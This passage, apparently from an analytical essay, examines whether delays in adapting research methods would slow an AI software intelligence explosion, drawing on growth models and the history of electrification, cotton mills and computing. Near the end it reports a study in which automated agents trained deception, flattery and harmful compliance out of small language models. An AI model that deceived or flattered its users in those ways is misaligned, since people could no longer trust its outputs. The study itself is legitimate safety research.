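The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied how such a minimum affects AI systems that improve their successors. He calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. Most models of an explosion have no generation time because they treat improvement as continuous. If each improvement helps with the next, these models can produce a singularity, in which AI capability reaches infinity in a finite time.

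With a fixed generation time, a singularity can't happen. Only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so A is finite at that date. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. A singularity requires generation times that shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... years add up to two years, while the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years grows without limit. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shorten in the second way and each multiplies A by 2^A, but there is still no singularity.

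Ord also shows that a continuous model gives the same result if today's rate of improvement depends on the level of capability a fixed time ago. The lag model behaves almost the same way once labor grows a lot during each lag. With a short-run σ of 0.71, the pace can never exceed 5.7 times what fully adapted methods would have given at the start of the lag. A fixed adaptation lag therefore rules out a singularity but still allows steady growth.

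An explosion can matter without a literal singularity, and the minimum doubling time decides how much it changes. In Eth and Davidson's example, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first three doublings take as long as in the original example, and every later one takes a month. Efficiency then rises 64-fold in the first eight months and about 4,000-fold a year after that. At Epoch AI's rate for software, that is six or seven years of progress in one. It falls short of Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion, a 100,000-fold gain within a year, which would need a doubling about every three weeks.

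Ord thinks the generation time is particularly likely to have a minimum. The self-improvement loops that could contribute take anywhere from decades (designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips) to months (improving the first and largest stage of training) to seconds (rewriting the tools and prompts around a finished model). The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI systems better, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays unchanged. Continued self-improvement might make each loop many times shorter, but probably only down to some minimum.

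Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases if each round of research improves capability by a fixed percentage. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as machines shorten each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then slows as the technology approaches its limits. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a 2026 model of the same feedback, the length of the development cycle also becomes a limit once research output is high.

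Ord's result concerns time, not compute, so it doesn't by itself favor the skeptics. A three-month floor on generation time would leave little of a software explosion, while a three-day floor would hardly be noticeable from outside. The adaptation lag isn't quite the same as generation time, since a developer could build several generations of AI systems without changing its research methods. The two limit progress separately, and whichever is more restrictive at a given moment matters more.

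### Gradual and sudden automation

How far methods have to catch up also depends on how quickly labor grows. If labor increased a thousandfold overnight, methods designed for human staff would raise the pace of research to 4.9 times its old level, which is 15% of the 31.6 times that adapted methods would allow. If the same increase were spread evenly over five years and methods lagged by twelve months, research would be at 91% of the pace possible with adapted methods when the increase ended. If it were spread over two years, the share would be 57%. Over one year, it would be 15% again, because methods would not yet have adapted to any of the increase.

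On this reasoning, gradual automation lets developers do much of the adapting before the explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains an earlier framework of Davidson's, which measures how gradual automation is by the calendar time between AI that can automate 20% of jobs and AI that can automate all of them. The essay notes that the more gradual path is ahead of the sudden one at every point. If both paths end on the same date, developers on the gradual path have better AI systems throughout and more time to learn to use them.

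Research methods adapt to the ratio of labor to compute, and that ratio has been falling. At the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, the number of researchers per unit of compute falls by more than a third each year. If human researchers were the only source of labor, present methods would be adapting to scarce labor. AI systems that help with research add labor, but developers that keep buying chips will learn to use abundant labor only to the extent that labor grows faster than their stock of chips.

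The other reason is that steady automation of tasks doesn't produce steady growth of labor. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a share s and people must do the rest. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity between them of 0.61. Even if AI did its share in unlimited quantity, research capacity could be at most

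(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people would manage alone. With half the tasks automated this limit is about 6. With three quarters it is 35, with nine tenths about 370, and with 99% more than 100,000. The limit rises slowly while AI takes over the first half of the work and enormously while it takes over the last tenth. Automation that looks gradual in a count of tasks could therefore still deliver most of its labor in a rush at the end, when a lag of a few months does the most damage.

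The actual rise would be less abrupt if the developer didn't have enough chips to run so many automated researchers. In the model, an explosion needs AI to take over the remaining tasks fast enough and, as a separate condition, software to become efficient enough that the same chips supply ever more AI labor. The paper expresses each condition as a return to research effort that must exceed one. Its central estimates from recent progress are 3.45 for the takeover of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion happens in 49% of its simulations. The efficiency estimate is so close to one that a modest error in measuring it would change whether the model predicts an explosion.

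The model fixes the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61. It has no elasticity between labor and research compute, because its only compute runs the automated researchers. The 49% probability therefore does not account for the scarcity of experiments, and accounting for it, or for the time it takes to adapt to that scarcity, would lower the probability.

### How long modeled explosions last

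A six-month adaptation period matters far more if an explosion takes four months than if it takes five years. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the duration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their simulation starts when a developer deploys AI systems that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises cognitive labor 900-fold, close to the thousandfold increase in the illustration, and compute stays constant from then on.

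In the paper's simulations, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends mainly on the returns to software research, estimated at 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The paper guesses that this distance equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The simulations give about a 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress fit into one year or less, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years do. The paper stresses that its inputs are partly guesswork and that readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

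In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of progress happen within one year, and in 41% they happen within four months. So nearly three quarters of the simulations that reach three years of progress within a year do so within four months, before a six-month redesign of research methods would be finished.

The model leaves no room for such a redesign. It holds the elasticity between cognitive labor and research compute at 1 from the first day, so there is no compute ceiling and methods always suit the current mix. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. They allow for scarce compute in other ways. The median initial speed-up of 8 is cautious, since their own formula gives 15 and most of their other estimates are higher still. Like Eth and Davidson, they also lower the returns for a fixed number of chips, from about 4 to 3, and then to 1.7 because researchers no longer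 get ever larger clusters for which nobody has yet designed algorithms. (The rest of the way to 1.2 reflects returns that worsen as software improves.)

The lag model's formula can be used to add an adaptation lag to their median case. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every 11 days. Labor grows in step with software, so it would double eight times during a three-month lag. The lag reduces the speed-up by less than those eight doublings imply, because slower progress also slows the growth of labor and gives methods time to catch up. With this effect and a short-run σ of 0.71, a three-month lag reduces the eightfold speed-up to about fivefold, and a twelve-month lag to a little over twofold.

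Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as it has. A three-month lag is about enough to move the median case below that rate. This arithmetic is rough, and it may count part of the loss twice because their figure of 8 already includes some caution about compute. But it suggests that even a lag of a few months could change the forecast.

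One of the paper's two variants that bear on time accounts for the need to train each new generation of AI from scratch. As progress accelerates, training runs must get shorter, and the developer uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. The results hardly change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year and a 19% chance of ten. The variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter as long as progress accelerates, which Ord doubts. He expects training times to reach a minimum that further efficiency gains can't reduce.

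The other variant replaces the sudden start with a gradual one, in which AI's boost to research grows over five years from 10% to its full size. Explosions become more dramatic, with a 59% chance of three years of progress within a year and a 32% chance of ten. But because this variant starts from today's less advanced software, Davidson and Houlden also raised the median returns from 1.2 to 1.7 and put the limits of software further away. They presume that these changes explain the difference. The variant also derives the boost from five years of growing compute, so its results don't show that gradual automation makes explosions bigger. And because σ is 1 throughout, the variant can't capture the main advantage of a gradual start, that methods have time to adapt.

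In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the whole economy. Research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Part of the acceleration comes from increased research spending and progress in other sectors, so this isn't a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Six years would leave much more time for adaptation than Davidson and Houlden's four months.

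They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI automates tasks fast enough. This matters for the dispute over σ because it describes a way to overcome scarcity without a high elasticity. Models of this kind hold the elasticity between tasks fixed, usually below 1, so the tasks that AI can't do limit output at any moment, but the limit rises as the number of those tasks falls. In *Efficiency vs Capability*'s version, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the lower σ is, the faster it must shrink.

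The same reasoning could apply to compute if the experiments that thinking can't replace are treated as the tasks that AI can't do, although neither paper makes that step. When researchers find a way to learn from a small experiment what used to take a large one, they reduce the share of research that depends on scarce compute, even if σ between the remaining experiments and everything else stays the same. With σ at 0.61, each halving of that share would raise the compute ceiling about sixfold. The ceiling would hardly limit a developer that halved the share every month, but it would constrain one that needed two years for each halving through most of a short explosion.

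## Why adapting production methods took years in other industries

No AI developer has yet had to redesign its research for a thousandfold increase in labor, so nobody knows from experience how long that would take. But economists and historians have studied how long other industries took to redesign their work around a major new technology. American factories got little out of electric motors until about 1920, some forty years after the first practical light bulbs. Cotton mills needed about two generations to learn how to manage their workers. Large American firms that bought computers in the late 1980s and early 1990s waited years for much of the benefit. The explosions that Davidson and Houlden simulate are mostly over within a year, so adaptation at any of these speeds would come too late to affect them.

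### Electric motors in American factories

The standard example is the arrival of electric power, and it comes from the economist Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) set out to explain why productivity was growing slowly in rich countries during a wave of inventions in microelectronics, communications and biotechnology, and compared that period with the arrival of electricity. Electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories in 1900, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a Faster, Please! newsletter essay on David's work.

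The productivity gains came in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labor used) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few inventions can't explain it. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

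In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel drove the machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. Firms that bought electric motors mostly kept the shafts at first, in an arrangement called group drive, where each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, firms could put up lighter single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the others. But getting all these benefits required a new building. David and Wright say the change was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace old factories that still worked.

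Other conditions also had to change. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917. After 1920, hourly wages relative to the general price level were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, mainly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants. David and Wright attribute the surge to all these developments coinciding. The forty years therefore don't measure how long engineers needed to work out how to design a good electric factory.

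### Spinning mills in France

Mechanized cotton spinning isolates that kind of search better, because French entrepreneurs had the machines before they knew how to organize a factory around them. British inventors developed three types of spinning machine in the 1760s and 1770s, and by the early 1800s French workshops were building all of them. The machines mostly ran on water power and were too expensive to leave unsupervised, so spinning moved from workers' homes into mills.

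Nobody had a standard design for a cotton mill. The machines had to work in step as a continuous line, with power carried to every floor. The vibration could shake the walls apart, and the cotton dust burned easily. Managers also had to find a new way to pay people. Spinners at home had been paid by the piece, but in a mill the whole line set the speed, so managers couldn't tell what any one worker had contributed. Some mills paid teams, and others hired entire families and paid them by the piece. Around 1830, the British industry settled on efficiency wages, which are higher than the going rate and so give workers a reason to keep their jobs.

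*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses records of individual French plants from around 1800 and the 1840s to compare cotton mills with metallurgy and paper milling, where people had worked in plants for centuries and could fit new equipment into existing buildings. Productivity in cotton mills rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, after mechanization, or about 1.8% a year. Most of the increase came from better mills replacing the least productive ones, which closed. In metallurgy and paper milling, plants improved across the whole range of productivity.

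Mills seem to have been searching for a good layout. Early owners chose the number of floors and the shape of the building almost at random, and later ones converged on similar designs. During the early phase, mills that opened later were more productive, even after Juhász and colleagues accounted for the mills' newer machines. If the difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the most experienced mills should have done better.

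The evidence is weaker on how long the search took. Productivity in metallurgy rose by 68% over a similar period without any reorganization, not much less than in cotton, and some of cotton's gain came from improved machines. The evidence for the need to reorganize comes mainly from which plants improved. For the duration, Juhász and colleagues rely on the historian Michael Huberman's estimate that efficient labor management took two generations to develop.

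### Computers and the productivity J-curve

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity gains are normally delayed after a technology with many uses arrives, because firms must also make investments that accountants don't record. Firms have to create new procedures, train workers, adapt software and give managers time to gain experience.

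Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a month, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around computers. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are making something valuable. When they return to ordinary work and the firm produces 120 units, measured productivity jumps by a third. This overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is the return on the earlier investment. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like the letter J. After adjusting for this error, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

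Firms had to wait years for much of the benefit of investing in computers. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to productivity and output as expected from any other investment of the same size. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large.

A more recent study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that some of the dip is a real loss. It uses Census Bureau surveys to examine how American manufacturers used AI for prediction and similar tasks in 2017 and 2021. At first, productivity was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation increase in a plant's AI use. Plants that used more AI also held more unfinished goods and shed workers. Early adopters that survived grew faster later, on average. The losses were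 mostly at older plants, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the losses at older businesses to dropping management practices that used to work. The paper is preliminary, and the data don't show when the net returns became positive.

An AI developer would probably go through a similar dip. Compute used to test new research methods is unavailable for ordinary experiments, so progress could slow down before it speeds up.

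### Which causes of delay apply to an AI laboratory

Adaptation took years in these cases for five reasons. Firms had to replace long-lived equipment, invent methods suited to the new technology, retrain people, and reorganize their work, and the new methods then had to spread from one firm to another. Some of these causes matter much more than others for a single laboratory where automated researchers do the research.

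**Replacing equipment** slowed electrification more than anything else. It matters much less for AI research, because the same chips can be used for different research methods. But developers bought their chips and designed their data centers for a particular mix of jobs, and chips spread across many sites to answer users' requests are hard to combine for one large training run.

Business commitments tie up more chips than hardware limits do. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that Meta used 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train its Llama 3 models. He adds that most research compute at the leading laboratories goes to fairly well-understood improvements for the next model. A developer could reassign all these chips quickly, but only by giving up revenue or delaying its next release.

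**Retraining people** is the easiest cause to dismiss for automated AI research. Once a developer has worked out a better procedure, it can give every copy of an automated researcher the same written instructions, or train the underlying model once and replace all the copies. Nobody could retrain human staff as fast as *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, expects AI workforces to change. It predicts that the leading laboratories' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and will consist mostly of AI systems that become more capable every month.

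Even in the historical cases, retraining may not have been the main problem. Metalworkers and paper makers also had to learn to use new equipment, but their industries didn't have cotton's long tail of poorly performing plants. Automated researchers might still have old habits of a kind, because they learn much of what they know about research from the work of people, who designed their experiments around scarce labor. Instructions can correct some of these habits, but deeper ones might need new training data, and there would be no examples of the new methods until some researchers had used them.

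**Reorganizing work** would be easier in some ways with automated researchers, because they don't need wages that reward effort and have no earlier way of life to give up. But mill owners also had to divide the work and check its quality, and a laboratory with a million automated researchers would have to do the same. Trammell's essay for Epoch AI gives Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate their work on one project, as an example of parallelization technology. Although he worries about an explosion, he thinks such technology has usually kept up in the past, so a shortage of research inputs mattered more.

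Checking is harder to delegate as long as people remain responsible. If a redesign needs ten consecutive decisions from managers and each takes a week, the approvals alone take ten weeks, however fast the researchers work. Developers could shorten this by delegating decisions to AI systems, but they would first need reason to trust those systems. Lambert doubts that laboratories will give automated researchers unrestricted control over billions of dollars' worth of compute.

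People at Anthropic have already changed how they work a good deal. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code isn't the same as research progress, and Anthropic says its AI systems don't yet design their own successors without people.

Inventing new methods remains a problem for any laboratory. The French mill owners found good layouts by building mills and seeing which ones did well. A laboratory would likewise have to try new research methods and compare the results, but each trial could be far shorter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cotton industry's sixty years from about 1770 to 1830 consisted of twenty three-year rounds of trial and error, each building on the last. Twenty rounds of three days would take two months. If each round took a month because testing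 a method required substantial experiments, twenty would take 20 months. Abundant labor can improve the choice of trials and perhaps reduce the number of rounds. It can also shorten each round to the extent that the delay comes from people rather than chips.

Some of the longest delays in the literature come from the time technologies take to spread from firm to firm. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average lag in adopting new technologies at 42 years and finds that non-Western countries then use them about half as intensively as Western ones. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 22.8% of US plants reported any use of AI in 2021. These lags would not delay a software intelligence explosion, which needs only one developer with enough chips and good enough methods, even if slower laboratories could take decades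 to catch up.

Diffusion also helped in the historical cases, though, because many firms tried different methods and an industry could improve as the bad ones failed. In French cotton spinning, this accounted for almost all of the improvement in the worst part of the industry, and existing mills rarely reformed themselves. Young plants likewise fared better in McElheran and colleagues' study of AI. If industries adapt mostly by replacing organizations that fail, a single laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't adapt that way, since no newcomer can replace it during the explosion.

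A laboratory could imitate the process internally by giving a new group of automated researchers a few percent of its research compute, letting them work as if they had founded a new company, and moving more compute to them if they did better than the existing groups. Founding such a group would take hours rather than years. Judging which group was doing better would take longer, and every group would get less compute than if there were only one.

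### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue that AI will change the world slowly. In a guide to their essay AI as Normal Technology, they describe four stages between an advance in AI and its effects on society. Developers must first improve the models, then turn them into useful products. Users must then learn to work with the products, and finally organizations and laws must adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. In slides that the World Bank published, Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories and says that "adoption happens at human speed".

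Most of this argument concerns the world outside AI labs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they could be right about hospitals and air traffic control while AI research itself sped up a hundredfold.

Narayanan has said, in a passage that the publisher O'Reilly quotes, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to these patterns. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems lie partly outside those systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also suspect that AI researchers are unusually bad at finding new paradigms. In his slides, Narayanan adds that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. On this view, developers need widespread use to make further progress, so slow adoption also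 slows research. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman asks whether developers can build artificial general intelligence in isolation from the real world.

Skeptics can strengthen these claims with the history of computers. Firms had to wait years for the gains because they needed to find out what to do differently. Long-lived equipment can't explain most of the delay, since firms could replace computers far more often than factory buildings and could copy software for almost nothing. If finding out what works is the hard part, it will be hard in AI research too, and perhaps harder than in an office. Lambert describes AI research as messy work that depends on looking through data, developing intuitions, and occasionally starting large training runs on little more than a hunch. When his team trained the Tülu 3 models,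 a small set of synthetic examples written to teach instruction following also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that a system optimizing a narrow score would have made it.

Lambert's 2025 doubts about what AI systems could discover are less convincing now. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published later on Interconnects, he accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are "abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs", but still expects no fast takeoff. His point about messiness also applies to stronger models. If researchers can't tell quickly whether a new method is better, more capable researchers will have the same trouble, though they may need fewer attempts.

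Adapting faster also takes more resources. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include adjustment costs in their model, so a firm that invests faster gives up more output for each unit it adds. They use this to help explain why firms can't instantly copy their competitors. A common simplification is that the resources used per week rise with the square of the speed. Under that assumption, a redesign done in one week instead of about two years, roughly a hundred times as fast, would use ten thousand times as many resources per week. If it would have occupied 10% of the human staff at normal speed, it would now occupy a workforce a thousand times as large as that staff. If it also needs compute, it could fit into a week only if it would have used no more than 0.01% of the developer's compute at normal speed.

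### Why software might be different

People who expect fast adaptation reply that the longest delays had physical or social causes. Firms waited for old factories to wear out, for immigration to slow, and for a generation of workers and managers to accept factory routines. Automated researchers can rewrite their tools in an afternoon, and every copy can use the new version at once. Davidson's expectation that they could reorganize research in days or weeks depends on this difference.

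Narayanan's point about learning by doing also applies less to AI research. A hospital's experience reaches a developer slowly, if at all, but a developer is the main user of its own research methods. When automated researchers try a new way of choosing experiments, they see the result in their own laboratory without needing anyone else to adopt it. The point applies more to skills that AI systems can practice only in the outside world, such as running a business or a chemical plant. A developer without access to such experience might make its training algorithms far more efficient and still not produce a system that is good at everything.

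The computer case is harder to answer in this way, because changing the software was the easy part. The firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study had to change the habits of thousands of employees while still serving customers. A laboratory whose researchers are AI systems would avoid much of that, but it would still face whatever share of the delay came from finding out what works. None of the studies measures that share. If it was a tenth, six to eight months of the five to seven years would remain, which is still long enough to weaken most of Davidson and Houlden's explosions considerably. If automated researchers could also do that part thirty times as fast as people, it would take about a week.

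## What fast and numerous automated researchers can speed up

In the historical cases, few people were responsible for finding better methods, and most of them also had a mill or an office to run. An AI developer in an explosion would have more researchers for this work than it could easily employ. Davidson's case for fast adaptation, in his research note for Forethought, depends on this difference. The note's forum version gives the example of a factory that doubles its workforce but not its machines. The workers get in each other's way until someone reorganizes the factory, and the new workers usually can't help with that. In AI research, the newcomers are researchers, and finding a better way to do research is a research problem, so the newcomers who make the old methods unsuitable can also work on replacing them. Davidson argues that with fast-thinking systems this could take "days or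 weeks" instead of years or decades.

He gives no calculation for that figure. It is plausible only if hardly any of the work has to wait for chips and automated researchers are good at the kind of thinking the redesign requires.

In Greenblatt's limiting case, automated researchers do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so the experiment needs no research compute. Any formula with a compute ceiling must therefore fail at some enormous quantity of labor, but no developer could reach that quantity. Suppose an automated researcher writes 100 words to carry out one multiplication, and its chips perform a trillion operations for each word. It then uses a hundred trillion operations to replace one. Even if better software cut the computation per word by a factor of a million, the replacement would still take a hundred million operations. The developer would do far better to use its chips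 for the experiment itself.

### More, faster and better researchers

The production function represents cognitive labor as a single quantity. A developer can increase it by running more copies of its automated researchers, by making each copy think faster, or by making each one better at research, but these changes have different effects when chips are scarce.

More copies help when the work divides into independent parts, such as a hundred possible changes to a training algorithm that a hundred researchers can examine at once. The benefit depends on how many worthwhile changes remain. The Foundation for American Innovation essay on self-improvement starts from a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's algorithms become about four times as efficient each year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would make that fortyfold.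 The essay considers this unlikely, because people may already have found most of the worthwhile gains. It suggests that automated researchers might only double the yearly gain, or raise it by a fifth. These are scenarios rather than estimates, and little is known about how much adding researchers would help by itself.

Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments. If an experiment runs for a day and a researcher needs four days to interpret it and prepare the next, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast finishes the cycle in a little over one day instead of five. More copies would shorten the cycle only if they could divide those four days of work among themselves.

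Better researchers are the most useful when chips are scarce, because they choose more informative experiments. Davidson's evidence for the size of this effect is a survey by the AI forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. They asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. The median answer was six times.

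Six is slightly above the compute ceiling of 5.7 for a σ of 0.71. Real companies already employ some of the best researchers, so the gain from today's staff would be smaller than six. Still, if the respondents are right, replacing ordinary researchers with the best existing ones would achieve much of the gain the formula allows for any number of superhuman ones. Either the formula sets the ceiling too low or the respondents overestimate the gain.

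The survey can't settle the question, because its eight respondents were guessing about a situation that none of them has seen. The best employees may also look better than they are because companies give them the most promising projects and the most compute, which not everyone could have at once. Davidson cited the survey before it was published and doesn't report the spread of the answers or how much compute the respondents assumed.

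A commenter on the forum version of the Forethought note reaches a similar conclusion by imagining worse researchers. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips, but its employees thought ten times more slowly and the best were only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guesses that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of speed and ability stopped exactly at the level of today's staff, so researchers who were ten times faster and all as good as OpenAI's best should speed up progress about tenfold or more.

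Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling, though he doesn't think it decisive. A skeptic can reply that the slow company would have chips to spare, while real companies always want more. The constant-elasticity formula is asymmetric in the same way. With α at 0.5 and a σ of 0.71, a company with a tenth of today's labor progresses about four times more slowly, but one with ten times the labor progresses only 2.4 times faster. Anyone sure that the slow company would be ten times slower has to reject that σ, but few people can be that sure about a hypothetical company.

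Automated researchers might also improve by learning from one another. In the same discussion, Davidson supposes that advancing the field by one step takes 1,000 experiments. A human expert might closely observe ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Another commenter replied that human colleagues also learn from each other's experiments, and that a sense of which ideas are promising goes out of date as the field moves on. Both points reduce the advantage, but a developer can train one system on all its experiment logs, which are more than any person could read.

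### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson suggests that a developer with abundant labor could, for example, design better experiments, stop them early, run smaller ones and optimize every part of the software. The developer could also analyze each run more deeply. Most of these techniques already exist, so it could start using them more heavily within days. Whether that would be enough depends on how much each one can help before researchers need to invent new ones.

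Several of them are in use in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques sped it up by another factor of 3, and ideas that originated in the competition by a factor of 1.6. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that a borrowed idea took about two hours for each 1% gain in speed and an original one about eight times as long. These estimates are rough because an AI model made them from the code, and they exclude the work of inventing the borrowed ideas. But they suggest that researchers can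 adopt known techniques much faster than they can invent new ones.

**Analyzing each run more deeply** needs no new technique. METR interviewed a speedrun contributor who looks through the trained model's weights for anomalies, forms a hypothesis and then tests it. For one record he spent about 20 hours exploring, mostly on ideas that failed, before he found a change that made training 0.7% faster. Automated researchers could give that much attention to every run. An AI system called Station has already found that the speedrun's compiled code was ignoring one of its settings, an error that people had missed for months. A reliable way to predict from such observations which change will work would save the most compute, but nobody has one yet.

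**Designing better experiments** partly means applying old statistics. Researchers already know how to vary several things in one experiment and how many repetitions they need to distinguish a small gain from noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress on the speedrun, but the gains vanished when METR reran their final versions. But researchers can't use statistics to decide which questions are worth asking. Another speedrun contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. Ruling out most of the failures beforehand would require a new method, and it is unclear how much thinking alone can contribute to inventing one.

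**Stopping experiments early** can save a lot of compute. Suppose nine experiments in ten fail and a researcher can recognize a failure after a fifth of the run. Ten experiments then use as much compute as 2.8 full ones, so the same chips can run about 3.6 times as many experiments. The gain can't exceed tenfold however early the researcher stops the failures, because the successful experiment still has to finish. Developers already stop runs that are clearly going wrong. Better predictions of the final result from the first part of a run would let them stop more runs early, but an improvement of half a percent may not show until the end.

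**Running smaller experiments** is also normal practice. The speedrun contributors mostly tested ideas on one chip and used all eight only for the final runs. Some small-scale discoveries carry over to much larger models. Muon, a procedure for updating a model's weights during training, came from the speedrun, which uses a model with 124 million parameters, and was later used to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Others don't carry over, and METR cites research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale. Researchers can't reliably tell from small runs which discoveries will carry over, and developing a way to do so would itself take some large runs.

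**Optimizing code** is where AI systems have the longest record. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity by scheduling jobs better (cited in Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). Such optimization requires no new research method, but the possible gains are limited. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a routine already running at half the chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. If training also depends on a second routine that uses as much compute and can't be improved by AI, even an infinitely fast first routine only halves the total compute.

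Any technique that gets more experiments from the same chips raises the compute ceiling in proportion, as long as the number of experiments limits progress. If early stopping allowed three times as many experiments and faster code twice as many, together they would allow six times as many, and the ceiling at a σ of 0.71 would rise from 5.7 to 34 times today's pace. This is a good reason to expect a quick gain from abundant labor, but the gain still available is smaller than these figures because developers already do some of this work, and each technique can deliver its gain only once.

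### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents can already rewrite existing software quickly. In 2026, agents ported 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. They could check their work without asking anyone because the old program defined what the new one had to do. Much of the code that researchers use can be checked the same way, so rewriting it would probably not delay a redesign for long. The port doesn't show how quickly agents can decide what to write when there is nothing to copy.

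*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, comes closer to research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read a shared literature survey and a ranking of the results so far, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five public tests whose questions the agents never saw, and disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

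For all ten problems, the top-ranked method did better than no treatment on a further test the agents didn't know about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human proposal on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while six human proposals closed 20% on average.

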